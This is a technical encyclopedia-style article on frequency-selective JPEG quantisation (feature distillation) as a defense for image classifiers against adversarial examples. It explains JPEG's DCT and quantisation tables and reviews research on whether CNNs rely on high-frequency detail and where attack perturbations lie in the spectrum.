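# Frequency-selective JPEG quantisation as a defense against adversarial examples

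## Adversarial examples and how JPEG discards detail

Frequency-selective JPEG quantisation defends image classifiers against images altered to fool them. The defender compresses each incoming image with a modified version of JPEG, the common file format for photographs, and decompresses it before passing it to the classifier. JPEG describes every small block of an image as a mixture of 64 wave patterns, from a flat tone to a fine checkerboard, and rounds the amount of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed number, called the quantisation step. A large step erases small alterations, but also small features of the picture. The defense therefore uses large steps for most patterns, to erase the alteration, and smaller steps for the patterns that, according to its designers, carry the detail the classifier needs.

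Liu, Liu and colleagues proposed the best-known version of this defense in *Feature Distillation* (2018), presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2019. They designed it for convolutional neural networks (CNNs), classifiers that pass small learned filters over an image. The defense works only on the image, so the defender can place it in front of an existing CNN without retraining the network.

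### Adversarial examples and the attacks that produce them

An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier mislabels it. The alteration is called the perturbation. *Defending AI with JPEG Compression* (Das, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car's traffic-sign recogniser, where an attacker can make the network misclassify a sign by changing the pixels too slightly for a person to notice.

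The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make to any pixel value, with values scaled from 0 to 1. If $x$ is the original image and $x'$ the altered one, then $|x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon$ for every pixel value $i$. Liu and colleagues use ε = 0.008 in some experiments, which is about two brightness levels on the 0–255 scale of an ordinary image file. The largest budget they try, 0.015, is just under four levels. The attacker may change any number of pixels, and many attacks change nearly all of them.

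Most attacks start from the loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the correct label, and from its gradient, which gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each pixel changes. The simplest attack is a single formula,

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big),$$

where $L$ is the loss and $y$ the correct label. This is the first entry in the table below.

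| Attack | How it works |
|---|---|
| FGSM (fast gradient sign method) | Moves every pixel up or down by ε, in one step, in the direction that raises the loss. |
| BIM (basic iterative method) | Takes many small FGSM steps, recomputes the gradient at each, and clips the total change at ε. |
| PGD (projected gradient descent) | Runs the same loop as BIM, usually from a random starting point within the budget. |
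| MIM (momentum iterative method) | Runs the loop with an accumulated average of past gradients, which helps the result fool other networks too. |
| DeepFool | Treats the network as linear near the image and nudges the image over the nearest boundary between classes. |
| Carlini–Wagner (CW) | Searches by optimisation for the smallest perturbation that makes a wrong class win. |

Only the first four attacks take ε as a setting. DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner look for the smallest change that fools the classifier, so the size of the perturbation varies from image to image. Carlini–Wagner has three versions, which minimise the number of altered pixels (CW0), the square root of the summed squared changes (CW2), or the largest single change (CW∞). CW0 alters few pixels but may change each one a lot. In all three versions, the attacker can also require the wrong class to win by a set margin, which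 makes the perturbation larger.

### Clean and attacked accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that the network classifies correctly after the defense has processed them. Attacked accuracy is the same share for attacked images. A defender wants both to be high, but coarser quantisation tends to raise attacked accuracy and lower clean accuracy.

Clean accuracy and attacked accuracy are often measured on different sets of images. Liu and colleagues measured clean accuracy on 1,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with one picture for each class. For attacked accuracy, they attacked the first 100 of those pictures that the undefended network had classified correctly. MobileNet, a small CNN that they used for many of their tests, classifies 69.5% of the 1,000 correctly with no defense and no attack, but it classifies all of the 100 correctly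 before the attack because they were selected that way. A defense can therefore score higher on attacked images than on clean ones. With only 100 images, the standard error is also about five percentage points for accuracies near 50%, so a gap of three or four points between two defenses means little.

Some papers report the attacker's success rate instead. Das takes the images that the model classified correctly before the attack and reports the percentage whose labels the attack flipped. Attacked accuracy on those images is 100% minus that percentage.

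### What the attacker knows

Accuracy under attack depends heavily on what the attacker knows. A gray-box attacker has the whole network, including its weights, but does not know that the defender will compress the image. The attacker computes the perturbation for the network alone, and the compression then disturbs it. This is a lenient test of the defense, because a perturbation that only just pushes an image over a class boundary may fail after almost any processing.

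A white-box attacker has the network and knows the full defense, including the quantisation steps, so they can look for a perturbation that survives the compression. Liu and colleagues call this the more challenging setting, and it is the natural standard for a defense whose details are public.

The transfer attacker, whom they call black-box, has neither the network's weights nor its exact design. This attacker trains or borrows a substitute network, computes adversarial examples against it, and relies on the tendency of such examples to fool other networks. In their test, the target is trained on images that have passed through feature distillation, and the substitute is trained on the original images. The setting thus differs from their gray-box test in both what the attacker knows and how the defender trained the target.

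A query attacker submits an image to the defended system, reads the label or confidence scores, adjusts the image and tries again. With enough queries, this attacker can estimate which changes hurt the classifier without needing a gradient. Many papers call both query and transfer attacks "black-box", but only query attacks take the compression into account, because every response includes its effect. An attack that uses knowledge of the defense or access to its outputs is called adaptive, and both white-box and query attackers can mount one.

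### JPEG step by step

The JPEG standard dates from 1992. An encoder usually starts by converting the image from red, green and blue into one brightness channel (luminance, Y) and two colour channels (chrominance, Cb and Cr). It then usually halves the resolution of the colour channels in both directions. Cogranne (2018) points out in *Determining JPEG Image Standard Quality Factor from the Quantization Tables* that this step alone removes half of all the samples. People rarely notice the loss because they see brightness more sharply than colour.

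The encoder next cuts each channel into blocks of 8×8 pixels and subtracts 128 from every value, so that the values centre on zero. To each block it applies the discrete cosine transform (DCT). Let $s_{yx}$ be the value in row $y$ and column $x$ of the block, with both indices running from 0 to 7. The DCT coefficient for vertical frequency $v$ and horizontal frequency $u$ is

$$S_{vu} = \tfrac{1}{4}\, C_u C_v \sum_{x=0}^{7}\sum_{y=0}^{7} s_{yx} \cos\frac{(2x+1)u\pi}{16} \cos\frac{(2y+1)v\pi}{16},$$

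with $C_0 = 1/\sqrt{2}$ and $C_u = C_v = 1$ for all other frequencies. Each coefficient gives the amount of one wave pattern in the block. For $u = v = 0$ both cosines equal 1, and the formula reduces to the sum of the 64 values divided by 8, or eight times the block's average. As $u$ grows the pattern alternates faster from left to right; as $v$ grows it alternates faster from top to bottom. The 64 positions in the resulting 8×8 table are the frequency bands, with the average at the top left and the finest checkerboard at the bottom right.

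The DCT converts a block's 64 pixel values into 64 coefficients without discarding anything, since the inverse transform recovers the block exactly, apart from limits of numerical precision. It sorts the block's content by fineness so that the next step can treat coarse and fine content differently. A zig-zag path through the table of coefficients, from the top left to the bottom right, puts the bands in approximate order from low to high frequency. Following this path in every block, as *Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) describes, gives 64 sequences of coefficients, one for each band, which makes it possible to study each band across the whole image.

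Quantisation comes next. The encoder divides each coefficient by the quantisation step $Q_{vu}$ for its band and rounds to the nearest integer; the decoder multiplies the integer by the same step:

$$q_{vu} = \mathrm{round}\!\left(\frac{S_{vu}}{Q_{vu}}\right), \qquad R_{vu} = q_{vu} \times Q_{vu}.$$

With a step of 30, a coefficient of 74 gives a quotient of 2.47, which rounds to 2, and the decoder returns 2 × 30 = 60. The decoder cannot recover the missing 14 units, because every coefficient between 45 and 75 comes back as 60. A coefficient of 6 gives 0.2, which rounds to 0, so its pattern disappears from the block. In general, the error is at most half a step, and any coefficient smaller in size than half a step becomes zero.

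| Step | 74 becomes | 6 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7, then 70 | 1, then 10 |
| 30 | 2, then 60 | 0, then 0 |
| 121 | 1, then 121 | 0, then 0 |

Quantisation removes precision, but its rounding can increase a coefficient as well as reduce it, as in the entries for 74 at step 121 and 6 at step 10.

*Learned JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* notes that the output of JPEG's rounding step is flat between its jumps, so its derivative is zero there and undefined at the jumps. An attacker who follows gradients back through the compression therefore gets no usable signal, unless they replace the rounding with a smooth approximation, as in the BPDA attack.

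After quantisation, the encoder packs the integers into a compact code without losing information. The decoder unpacks them, multiplies them by the quantisation steps, applies the inverse DCT, adds 128, limits the results to between 0 and 255, and converts the channels back to red, green and blue. Liu and colleagues describe quantisation as the only step that loses information, which is true only for the coefficients. Reducing the colour resolution also discards detail, and rounding the final pixel values to whole numbers discards a little more.

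### The standard table and the quality factor

The 64 steps form the quantisation table. Most software starts from the table below, which *Generating Images with Sparse Representations* (2021) gives for the luminance channel. Horizontal frequency increases from left to right and vertical frequency from top to bottom.

| | u=0 | u=1 | u=2 | u=3 | u=4 | u=5 | u=6 | u=7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
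| **v=0** | 16 | 11 | 10 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 51 | 61 |
| **v=1** | 12 | 12 | 14 | 19 | 26 | 58 | 60 | 55 |
| **v=2** | 14 | 13 | 16 | 24 | 40 | 57 | 69 | 56 |
| **v=3** | 14 | 17 | 22 | 29 | 51 | 87 | 80 | 62 |
| **v=4** | 18 | 22 | 37 | 56 | 68 | 109 | 103 | 77 |
| **v=5** | 24 | 35 | 55 | 64 | 81 | 104 | 113 | 92 |
| **v=6** | 49 | 64 | 78 | 87 | 103 | 121 | 120 | 101 |
| **v=7** | 72 | 92 | 95 | 98 | 112 | 100 | 103 | 99 |

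The steps run from 10, near the top left, to 121, near the bottom right. The rise is uneven, and the finest checkerboard has a step of only 99, but JPEG generally stores low frequencies finely and high frequencies coarsely. The table for the colour channels is coarser overall, with a step of 99 in 51 of its 64 bands.

These numbers come from experiments on human vision. CCITT (1992), the standards body behind the JPEG specification, explains that they are based on "psychovisual thresholding", which roughly means how strong each pattern must be before a viewer notices it. People are less sensitive to fine detail than to broad changes of tone, so a large error in a high-frequency band matters little to them. CCITT offers the table only as an example, warns that it may not suit a particular application, and sets no default, so an encoder may use any table. The table is stored in the file, and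 *Quantization Guided JPEG Artifact Correction* (2020) stresses that the decoder reads the steps directly from there. A defender can therefore redesign all 64 steps and still produce files that ordinary software opens.

Most users set the quantisation table indirectly, by choosing a quality factor (QF) from 1 to 100 that the software uses to scale the whole table. The JPEG specification does not contain this setting, although Cogranne credits it to the annex that prints the example tables. The usual scaling rule comes from the Independent JPEG Group, which wrote the widely used libjpeg software. The program multiplies every step by 50/QF when QF is below 50, and by 2 − QF/50 otherwise, then rounds the result and keeps it between 1 and 255. At QF 50 the multiplier is 1, so the table stays as printed.

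| QF | Smallest luminance step | Largest luminance step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1 |
| 90 | 2 | 24 |
| 75 | 5 | 61 |
| 50 | 10 | 121 |
| 20 | 25 | 255 |
| 10 | 50 | 255 |
| 1 | 255 | 255 |

A quality factor (QF) of 75 halves the steps in the quantisation table, and CCITT notes that halved steps usually give an image almost indistinguishable from the source. Between the extremes, changing the QF raises or lowers all the steps together. A defender who wants coarser steps in the low bands therefore has to accept much coarser ones in the high bands. Raising the smallest step from 10 to 25, for example, requires lowering the QF to 20, where the largest steps reach the ceiling of 255.

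The link to human vision was at first an argument for standard JPEG as a defense. Das reasoned that compression might remove adversarial perturbations because people cannot see them and JPEG discards what people cannot see. However, people can miss a change of two brightness levels simply because it is small, whatever its frequency, and the standard table has its finest steps in the low bands, so JPEG may keep some perturbations that people cannot see. Liu and colleagues also object that the table preserves the detail that matters to the human eye, while a CNN may depend on different detail.

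## The hypothesis that CNNs rely on high-frequency components

The high-frequency hypothesis combines four claims: CNNs use fine detail, people barely see this detail, it makes CNNs more accurate, and it leaves them open to attack. Each claim needs its own test. Liu and colleagues based feature distillation on a version of this hypothesis.

| Claim | A test of it |
|---|---|
| CNNs can respond to high-frequency detail | Show a trained CNN only the high frequencies and see whether it still names the object. |
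| The detail predicts labels on new images | Train a CNN on high frequencies alone and test it on new images filtered in the same way. |
| Ordinary CNNs need the detail for their accuracy | Remove the detail, at test time or already in training, and measure the loss. |
| Reliance on the detail makes CNNs vulnerable | Reduce the reliance and see whether attacks become harder. |

Evidence that a CNN responds to fine detail is often mistaken for evidence that it needs that detail, when the coarse content of the image might have led to the same label. A network can also depend on detail that the task doesn't require. One trained on full images may do badly on filtered ones, even if a network trained on filtered images from the start does almost as well as the original. A defender who puts compression in front of an existing CNN therefore has to consider how much accuracy that network loses.

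### Splitting an image by frequency

The fullest statement of the hypothesis comes from Wang, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks*, a paper presented at CVPR in 2020. They use the Fourier transform, which resembles the DCT but covers the whole image at once instead of one block at a time. Let $z$ be the transform of image $x$, arranged with the lowest frequency at the centre $c$. A circle of radius $r$ around the centre separates the low part from the high part:

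$$z_l(i,j) = \begin{cases} z(i,j) & \text{if } \lVert (i,j) - c \rVert \le r \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad z_h = z - z_l.$$

Transforming $z_l$ and $z_h$ back gives two images, $x_l$ and $x_h$, which add up to the original. The low-frequency image $x_l$ looks like a slightly blurred copy of the original, and the high-frequency image $x_h$ is nearly invisible without a contrast boost.

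Most of their experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, each 32 pixels wide. A pattern with $r$ cycles across 32 pixels is about as fine as the JPEG pattern with horizontal frequency $u = r/2$, so a radius of 4 corresponds to $u = 2$ and a radius of 12 to $u = 6$. The circle contains about 5% of the Fourier coefficients at $r = 4$ and about 43% at $r = 12$. At $r = 16$ it touches the sides of the spectrum, so only the corners, about 22% of the coefficients, still count as high-frequency.

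### Responding to fine detail alone

Wang and colleagues show eight CIFAR-10 test images, each split at $r = 12$ into low- and high-frequency parts, with the labels assigned by ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN. The network classifies the originals and the high-frequency parts correctly but misclassifies the low-frequency parts, although these look almost the same as the originals to a person. These examples establish that a CNN can respond to high-frequency detail and can even classify by it when the coarse content points to a different label. They do not show how often this happens, because Wang and colleagues selected them to illustrate the effect.

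Their test of an object detector is more informative about how often CNNs use high-frequency components, since it covers all 5,000 validation images of COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The detector reaches a mean average precision (the standard score for finding and naming objects) of 35.6% on the original images. When the images are split at $r = 128$, it reaches 27.5% on the low-frequency part alone and 10.7% on the high-frequency part alone. The detector thus gets some information from fine detail, which it never saw in isolation during training, but much less than from coarse content.

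Wang and colleagues also tested whether the useful detail is specifically high-frequency or whether any faint residue would do. They repeated their split with the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes an image as a sum of simple layers ordered by strength. Keeping only the strongest layers blurs the picture, much as a low-pass filter does. They found far fewer images that the network classified from the weak residue alone, and concluded that CNNs exploit something more specific than noise. Jere, Kumar and Koushanfar (2020) dispute this in *A Singular Value Perspective on Model Robustness*. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the accuracy of the CNN ResNet-50 rose sharply as they added SVD layers 50 to 100, which in their view contribute nothing meaningful to a human viewer. They also report that networks trained only on the weak layers generalise to ordinary test images. The two findings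 are compatible, because Wang and colleagues looked for images that an ordinary network classifies from the residue alone, whereas Jere and colleagues measured what the residue adds to a picture and what a network can learn from it.

### Predicting labels on new images

To compare how well the low- and high-frequency components generalise, Wang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 training images containing only one or the other, then tested it on the unfiltered test images. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy, and the same network trained on unfiltered images reaches 85.6%.

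| Radius r | Test accuracy after training on the low part | Test accuracy after training on the high part |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 61.7% | 20.0% |
| 8 | 71.5% | 9.2% |
| 12 | 75.2% | 10.0% |
| 16 | 77.1% | 12.8% |

These figures seem to count against the hypothesis. Training on the high-frequency part gives an accuracy of twice the chance rate at $r = 4$, where that part includes all but the coarsest content, and roughly the chance rate from $r = 8$ on. Wang and colleagues conclude that the low-frequency part is much more "generalizable", and the figures show that a rule learned from it carries over to whole images, while one learned from the high-frequency part does not.

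The figures do not show that high-frequency detail is useless for prediction. A network trained on the high part is tested on images that also contain low frequencies, which were absent from its training data. The power of natural images falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so this unfamiliar content dominates the test images. For the network trained on the low part, the unfamiliar content is the high frequencies, which are faint. Training accuracy does not settle whether high-frequency detail is useful. All four networks trained on the high part reach between 94% and 99%, but they may have memorised their training images, since ResNet-18 can also fit CIFAR-10 with randomly shuffled labels if it trains for longer.

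A fair test has to filter the training and test images in the same way, as Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) did with ImageNet in *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*. With severe high-pass filtering, which keeps only the high frequencies, their CNN classified more than 50% of the test images correctly, although the images were nearly invisible to people. Guessing among 1,000 classes would give 0.1%. With severe low-pass filtering, which turned the images into blobs of colour, accuracy was still above 30%. High-frequency detail and very coarse content therefore both predict labels on new ImageNet images.

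Some of this predictive detail may have little to do with the object. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024), a network trained to identify which dataset an image came from reached 79.2% accuracy on high-pass images alone. Fine detail evidently carries traces of how people collected, took or processed the images. Benchmark test images usually come from the same source as the training images, so such a cue can raise the test score but fail on images from other sources. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, had already proposed this to explain why CNNs generalise well to test sets but fail on adversarial examples.

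### Needing the detail for accuracy

Jo and Bengio trained a 200-layer ResNet on each of several versions of CIFAR-10 and tested each network on every version. One version kept only frequencies within a radius of 11, or about 37% of the coefficients. In another, a fixed random mask deleted about a tenth of the coefficients, spread across all frequencies. They chose both filters so that a person could still recognise the objects. The accuracies below are calculated from their reported error rates.

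| Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on low-pass images | Tested on randomly filtered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 94.8% | 76.6% | 88.7% |
| Low-pass | 93.7% | 92.9% | 82.9% |
| Randomly filtered | 93.5% | 65.8% | 94.1% |
| All three together | 94.6% | 92.8% | 93.7% |

The network trained on originals depends on the high frequencies, losing 18 points of accuracy when they are removed. But the task hardly requires them, since the network trained without them classifies the originals almost as well, at 93.7%. The pattern was the same on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. Removing the high frequencies lowered the ordinary network's accuracy from 98.1% to 91.7%, while a network trained on low-pass images reached 96.4% on the originals.

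The random filter makes it harder to interpret these results as a preference for high frequencies. It leaves most high frequencies in place, yet it lowers the ordinary network's score by six points and the low-pass network's by more. Jo and Bengio draw the broader conclusion that CNNs rely on whatever frequency statistics their training images have.

Yin and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a low-pass filter in front that kept a 45×45 square of the 224×224 Fourier coefficients. That is about 4% of them, equivalent to fewer than three of JPEG's 64 frequency bands. Clean accuracy fell only from 76.2% to 70.8%. On CIFAR-10, a filter that kept 22% of the coefficients reduced it from 96.3% to 92.4%. A CNN trained on low-pass-filtered images can therefore do without most fine detail and lose about four or five points of accuracy, which is a real loss but much smaller than the word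 "rely" suggests.

In Wang and colleagues' table, a network trained on the low-frequency components at $r = 12$ reaches 75.2% accuracy on the original images, against 85.6% for ordinary training. Jo and Bengio lost only one point with a slightly stricter filter, so the radius cannot explain the larger drop. The difference is probably due to training, since Jo and Bengio trained a much deeper network with flipped and shifted copies of the images, and their ordinary network is nine points more accurate. The apparent need for high frequencies may therefore be partly a result of weak training.

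All of these experiments also share a weakness in their choice of cut-off. A radius that looks natural can put nearly all of the image's energy (the summed squares of its coefficients) on one side, which makes the comparison uneven. Abello, Hirata and Wang (2021), in *Dissecting the High-Frequency Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead divided the spectrum into rings of equal energy. They used five rings for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and ten for the larger images of a nine-class version of ImageNet and the face collection VGGFace2. They trained three families of CNN on unfiltered images, removed one ring at a time from the test images, and recorded the drop in accuracy.

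The results depended mainly on the dataset. The third and fourth rings mattered most on CIFAR-10, and the second and third on SVHN. On the larger ImageNet images and on faces, the lower rings tended to matter more. The architecture changed the size of the drops but hardly their pattern, and depth made little difference. Abello and colleagues found "no clear-cut evidence for or against" a high-frequency bias and thought "mid-frequency" described their results better. The rings have equal energy but not necessarily equal information, since the top ring contains far more separate frequencies than the bottom one. If anything, this should have favoured the high-frequency hypothesis, but the top ring was not the most important on any of the four datasets.

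Other measurements also provide evidence against a general rule. Lin, Gao and Sang (2022) conclude in *Investigating and Explaining the Frequency Bias in Image Classification* that CNNs exploit high frequencies much less than low and middle ones. Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo (2023) find in *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* that the frequencies a network is most sensitive to vary with the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A quantisation table tuned for one network on one dataset may therefore work badly for another.

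### Corollary 1: a conflict between accuracy and robustness

The claim about vulnerability has a formal version, which Wang and colleagues call Corollary 1. They define robustness as the share of images that the network $f$ labels correctly whatever the attacker does within the budget, so a single wrong answer anywhere within distance $\varepsilon$ of an image counts as a failure on that image. The argument has three premises:

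1. People perceive only the low part of an image, while a CNN perceives both parts. A person therefore gives $x$ and $x_l$ the same label, $y$.
2. For the network in question, there is at least one image whose label changes when the high part disappears: $f(x) \ne f(x_l)$.
3. The budget is larger than the distance between that image and its low part: $\varepsilon > d(x, x_l)$.

The network therefore cannot be both accurate and robust on this image. If it labels $x$ correctly, it must label $x_l$ incorrectly, by the second premise. A person would still give $x_l$ the label $y$, and the budget allows the attacker to submit it, so $x_l$ is a successful adversarial example. If the network labels $x$ incorrectly, it is not accurate on $x$.

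The proof is valid, but its conclusion is weak because it doesn't establish what share of images is affected. The second premise requires only one image, and the eight pictures selected from CIFAR-10 satisfy it.

The corollary also does not establish a trade-off in the usual sense, where a gain in robustness lowers accuracy. It concerns a fixed network that already gives $x$ and $x_l$ different labels. Since the attacker can choose either $x$ or $x_l$, such a network fails the robustness test on this image whether or not it labels $x$ correctly. A different network could label both versions correctly, and no premise implies that it would be less accurate overall. Jo and Bengio's network trained on low-pass images is close to an example, with 93.7% accuracy on originals and 92.9% on low-pass images. The proof would also work if the low-pass filter were replaced by any other alteration that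 changes the network's label but not a person's, such as a slight rotation.

The third premise is the most restrictive one at the budgets common in this field. The budget applies to every pixel, so $x$ and $x_l$ must differ by less than ε everywhere in the image. Low-pass filtering changes flat regions very little but sharp edges a good deal. In a 32-pixel-wide image with a dark left half and a lighter right half, splitting the frequencies at $r = 12$ changes the pixels beside the edge by one eighth of the difference in brightness, and splitting at $r = 4$ changes them by three eighths.

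| Budget ε | Greatest edge contrast allowed at r = 12 | Greatest edge contrast allowed at r = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 (about 0.031), common for CIFAR-10 | 25% of the brightness range | 8% |
| 0.008, used by Liu and colleagues | 6% | 2% |

One stronger edge of this kind is enough to prevent the attacker from reaching $x_l$. Ordinary photographs usually contain several, so the third premise probably fails for most of them at these budgets. The premise can hold for hazy or low-contrast pictures, or when the filter removes only the very highest frequencies, but then the second premise is harder to satisfy.

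Yet attacks at these budgets succeed on nearly every image. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, PGD with ε = 0.03 reduces the accuracy of an undefended ResNet-18 to 0.3%. The attacker does not have to reach $x_l$, because many other perturbed images lie within the budget. Corollary 1 can therefore explain only a small part of the vulnerability.

### Whether less reliance makes CNNs safer

A more direct test is to make a CNN less sensitive to high frequencies and attack it again. Wang and colleagues did this by smoothing the filters in the first layer of a trained ResNet-18. They added to each weight the sum of its eight neighbours, multiplied by a factor ρ. This weakens the filter's response to rapid changes between pixels. They compared the result with adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images.

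| Network | Clean accuracy | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | PGD, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, smoothed with ρ = 1 | 63.1% | 17.1% | 8.6% |
| Adversarially trained | 70.7% | 43.5% | 40.3% |

Smoothing helps a little against both attacks, which gives some support to the claim that reliance on fine detail contributes to vulnerability. But it lowers clean accuracy by 22 points, and the network still misclassifies more than 90% of the images under PGD. Part of the loss in clean accuracy comes from altering the filters without retraining the later layers, so retraining might improve the trade-off somewhat. Wang and colleagues observe that adversarially robust networks tend to have smooth filters, but that smooth filters do not always make a network robust.

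Yin and colleagues added single wave patterns to test images, one at a time, at frequencies across the spectrum. The ordinary CNN was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies, so an attacker who loses access to the high ones can look for errors at lower ones. This test does not measure where attackers' perturbations actually lie in the spectrum. Filtering can also make a network more robust to some distortions but less robust to others. On ImageNet, the low-pass front end raised accuracy on images distorted as if by frosted glass from 41.9% to 60.0%, but lowered it on foggy images from 57.2% to 40.3%. These are natural corruptions, not attacks, but the results show that a network deprived of fine detail becomes more dependent on the coarse content that remains.

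Adversarially trained networks do not fit the simple version of the claim either. *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness* (2023) added noise at different frequencies to find the range on which people and networks depend. People use a range one octave wide, whose highest frequency is twice its lowest. The networks' range was two to four times as wide, and noise at both its low and high ends harmed them. Properties of this range explained 66% of the variation in robustness among adversarially trained networks, which suggests that frequency use and vulnerability are related. However, adversarial training made the networks more robust while widening the range further. If a wide range were the main cause of vulnerability, one would expect robust networks to have a narrower one.

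The evidence does support the more limited claim that a small change at middle and high frequencies does comparatively great damage, even where the network depends more on low frequencies overall. When Abello and colleagues divided each drop in accuracy by the mean squared change to the pixels, the middle and high rings scored higher than the low ones on every dataset. This gives an attacker who can change the pixels only by a fixed amount a reason to target those frequencies, and a defender a reason to quantise them coarsely, though doing so does not guarantee that the network will be safe.

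### Modern CNNs and vision transformers

The early experiments mostly used CNNs with standard training, often on 32×32-pixel images. Recent work covers newer training methods and vision transformers, which split an image into patches and relate all patches to one another instead of relying on small sliding filters.

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much accuracy networks keep when a filter suppresses one kind of visual information. To suppress texture, they smoothed surfaces while preserving strong edges. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its original accuracy, although smoothing at nearly the same setting removed about half of the high-frequency energy. To suppress local shape, they cut each image into a 6×6 grid and shuffled the pieces. By their measure, this left all the high-frequency energy in place.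 The same network kept only 28% of its accuracy, so fine texture was not enough for it without the arrangement of edges and parts.

Better training reduced the problem. A ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy on shuffled images, and ConvNeXt V2, a recent CNN, kept 65%, compared with 76% for people. Burgert and colleagues used mostly pictures that a pretrained ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, so these figures may overstate how well CNNs would do on a random sample. Their texture filter also isn't a true low-pass filter, because it keeps sharp edges, which contain high frequencies. Even so, the 18-point loss that Jo and Bengio measured in 2017 is doubtful evidence about the networks a defender would use today.

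The claim that networks respond to detail people do not use has held up better. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) compared the mistakes of a large vision transformer trained on captioned images (an OpenCLIP ViT-H-14) with those of people who saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The model scored 0.28 on a scale of agreement about which images are hard, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Blurring its input raised the score to 0.37, although the people had seen unblurred pictures. Most of the other models tested also became more human-like with some blur. Fine detail thus still affects which mistakes modern networks make, though the agreement score does not measure how much the detail contributes to accuracy.

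*Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio, 2025) searched for the set of frequencies that best preserves a trained network's performance on each ImageNet class. For some classes, about 5% of the frequencies were enough for a high rate of correct answers, in both CNNs and transformers. For many others, the best set of that size gave almost no correct answers. The useful frequencies differed between classes and mostly corresponded to textures, and the search did not require them to be high. These results support Jo and Bengio's proposal that networks take narrow statistical shortcuts more than they support a special role for high frequencies.

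Transformers differ from CNNs most clearly under attack. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs*, made adversarial examples with ε = 8/255 and passed them through low-pass filters of increasing width. CNNs were almost equally accurate on attacked and clean images when the filter kept only the lowest frequencies. As the filter let through more detail, accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose to about 40% and then fell to zero, so the middle and high frequencies of the perturbation caused most of the accuracy loss. Transformers were already 10 to 20 points less accurate on attacked images than on clean ones at low and middle frequencies. Chen and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the filter, so even the 40% comes from a lenient test. A quantisation table that is coarse mainly in the high bands would probably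 protect a transformer less than a CNN, since more of the harmful perturbation would pass through the finely quantised low bands.

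## Where adversarial perturbations lie in the frequency spectrum

A quantisation table can remove a perturbation only in the frequency bands that contain it. Evidence about which bands a CNN uses does not show which bands those are. For example, some of a network's accuracy may depend on fine detail, while an attacker fools it through coarse patterns. Large steps in the high bands would then reduce accuracy without stopping the attack.

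The DCT makes it possible to study the perturbation on its own. Because the transform is linear, the coefficients of an attacked image are the original's coefficients plus the perturbation's. For a small perturbation, the rise in the classifier's loss is approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \sum_k G_k D_k,$$

where $k$ runs over all frequency bands in all blocks, $D_k$ is the perturbation's coefficient, and $G_k$ is the corresponding coefficient of the loss gradient, which measures how sensitive the network is to that pattern. A band contributes to the damage only if the attacker changes it and the network responds to the change. Compression acts on $D_k$ alone.

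*Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) calls the published findings on frequency contradictory. Part of the conflict arises because some studies measured $D_k$, some $G_k$ and others the resulting damage.

### Measurements of ordinary attacks

Liu and colleagues measured $D_k$ by attacking ImageNet pictures with FGSM and computing the mean and standard deviation of the perturbation's DCT coefficients in each of the 64 bands. The perturbation had almost the same strength in every band. This is their main argument against standard JPEG, whose small quantisation steps in the low bands leave part of such a perturbation in place. Even a filter that deleted the upper 48 bands would leave a quarter of the perturbation's energy and only halve its typical size.

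Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Frequency-Based Explanation for Robust CNN*, instead found that perturbations changed mostly the middle and high frequencies. They attacked 200 CIFAR-10 images with FGSM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and the query attack SimBA, and all four attacks showed this pattern. However, their measure divides each change by the clean image's corresponding coefficient. Natural images have much larger coefficients at low frequencies, so an evenly spread perturbation looks like a high-frequency one. For example, a change of 2 units is 0.5% of a coefficient of 400 but 50% of a coefficient of 4. Their result is therefore compatible with an even spread.

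They also give a theoretical reason for attackers to prefer high frequencies. If $X_0$ is the zero-frequency coefficient of the image's Fourier transform, then

$$\sum_i |x'_i - x_i| \ge |X'_0 - X_0|,$$

so a large change at the lowest frequency requires a large total change to the pixels. But the same inequality holds for every other frequency, because each Fourier coefficient is a sum of pixel values multiplied by numbers of absolute value 1. It gives the attacker no reason to avoid the low ones.

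Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021) report in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* that the frequencies where adversarial perturbations lie depend on the dataset. They ran PGD against ResNet-18 and took the DCT of the gradient of the network's highest class score, a quantity close to $G_k$. This gradient was strongest at high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but at low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, a reduced version with smaller images. The pattern held when they used a different CNN, shrank the larger images, or limited the summed squared change instead of the largest change to any pixel.

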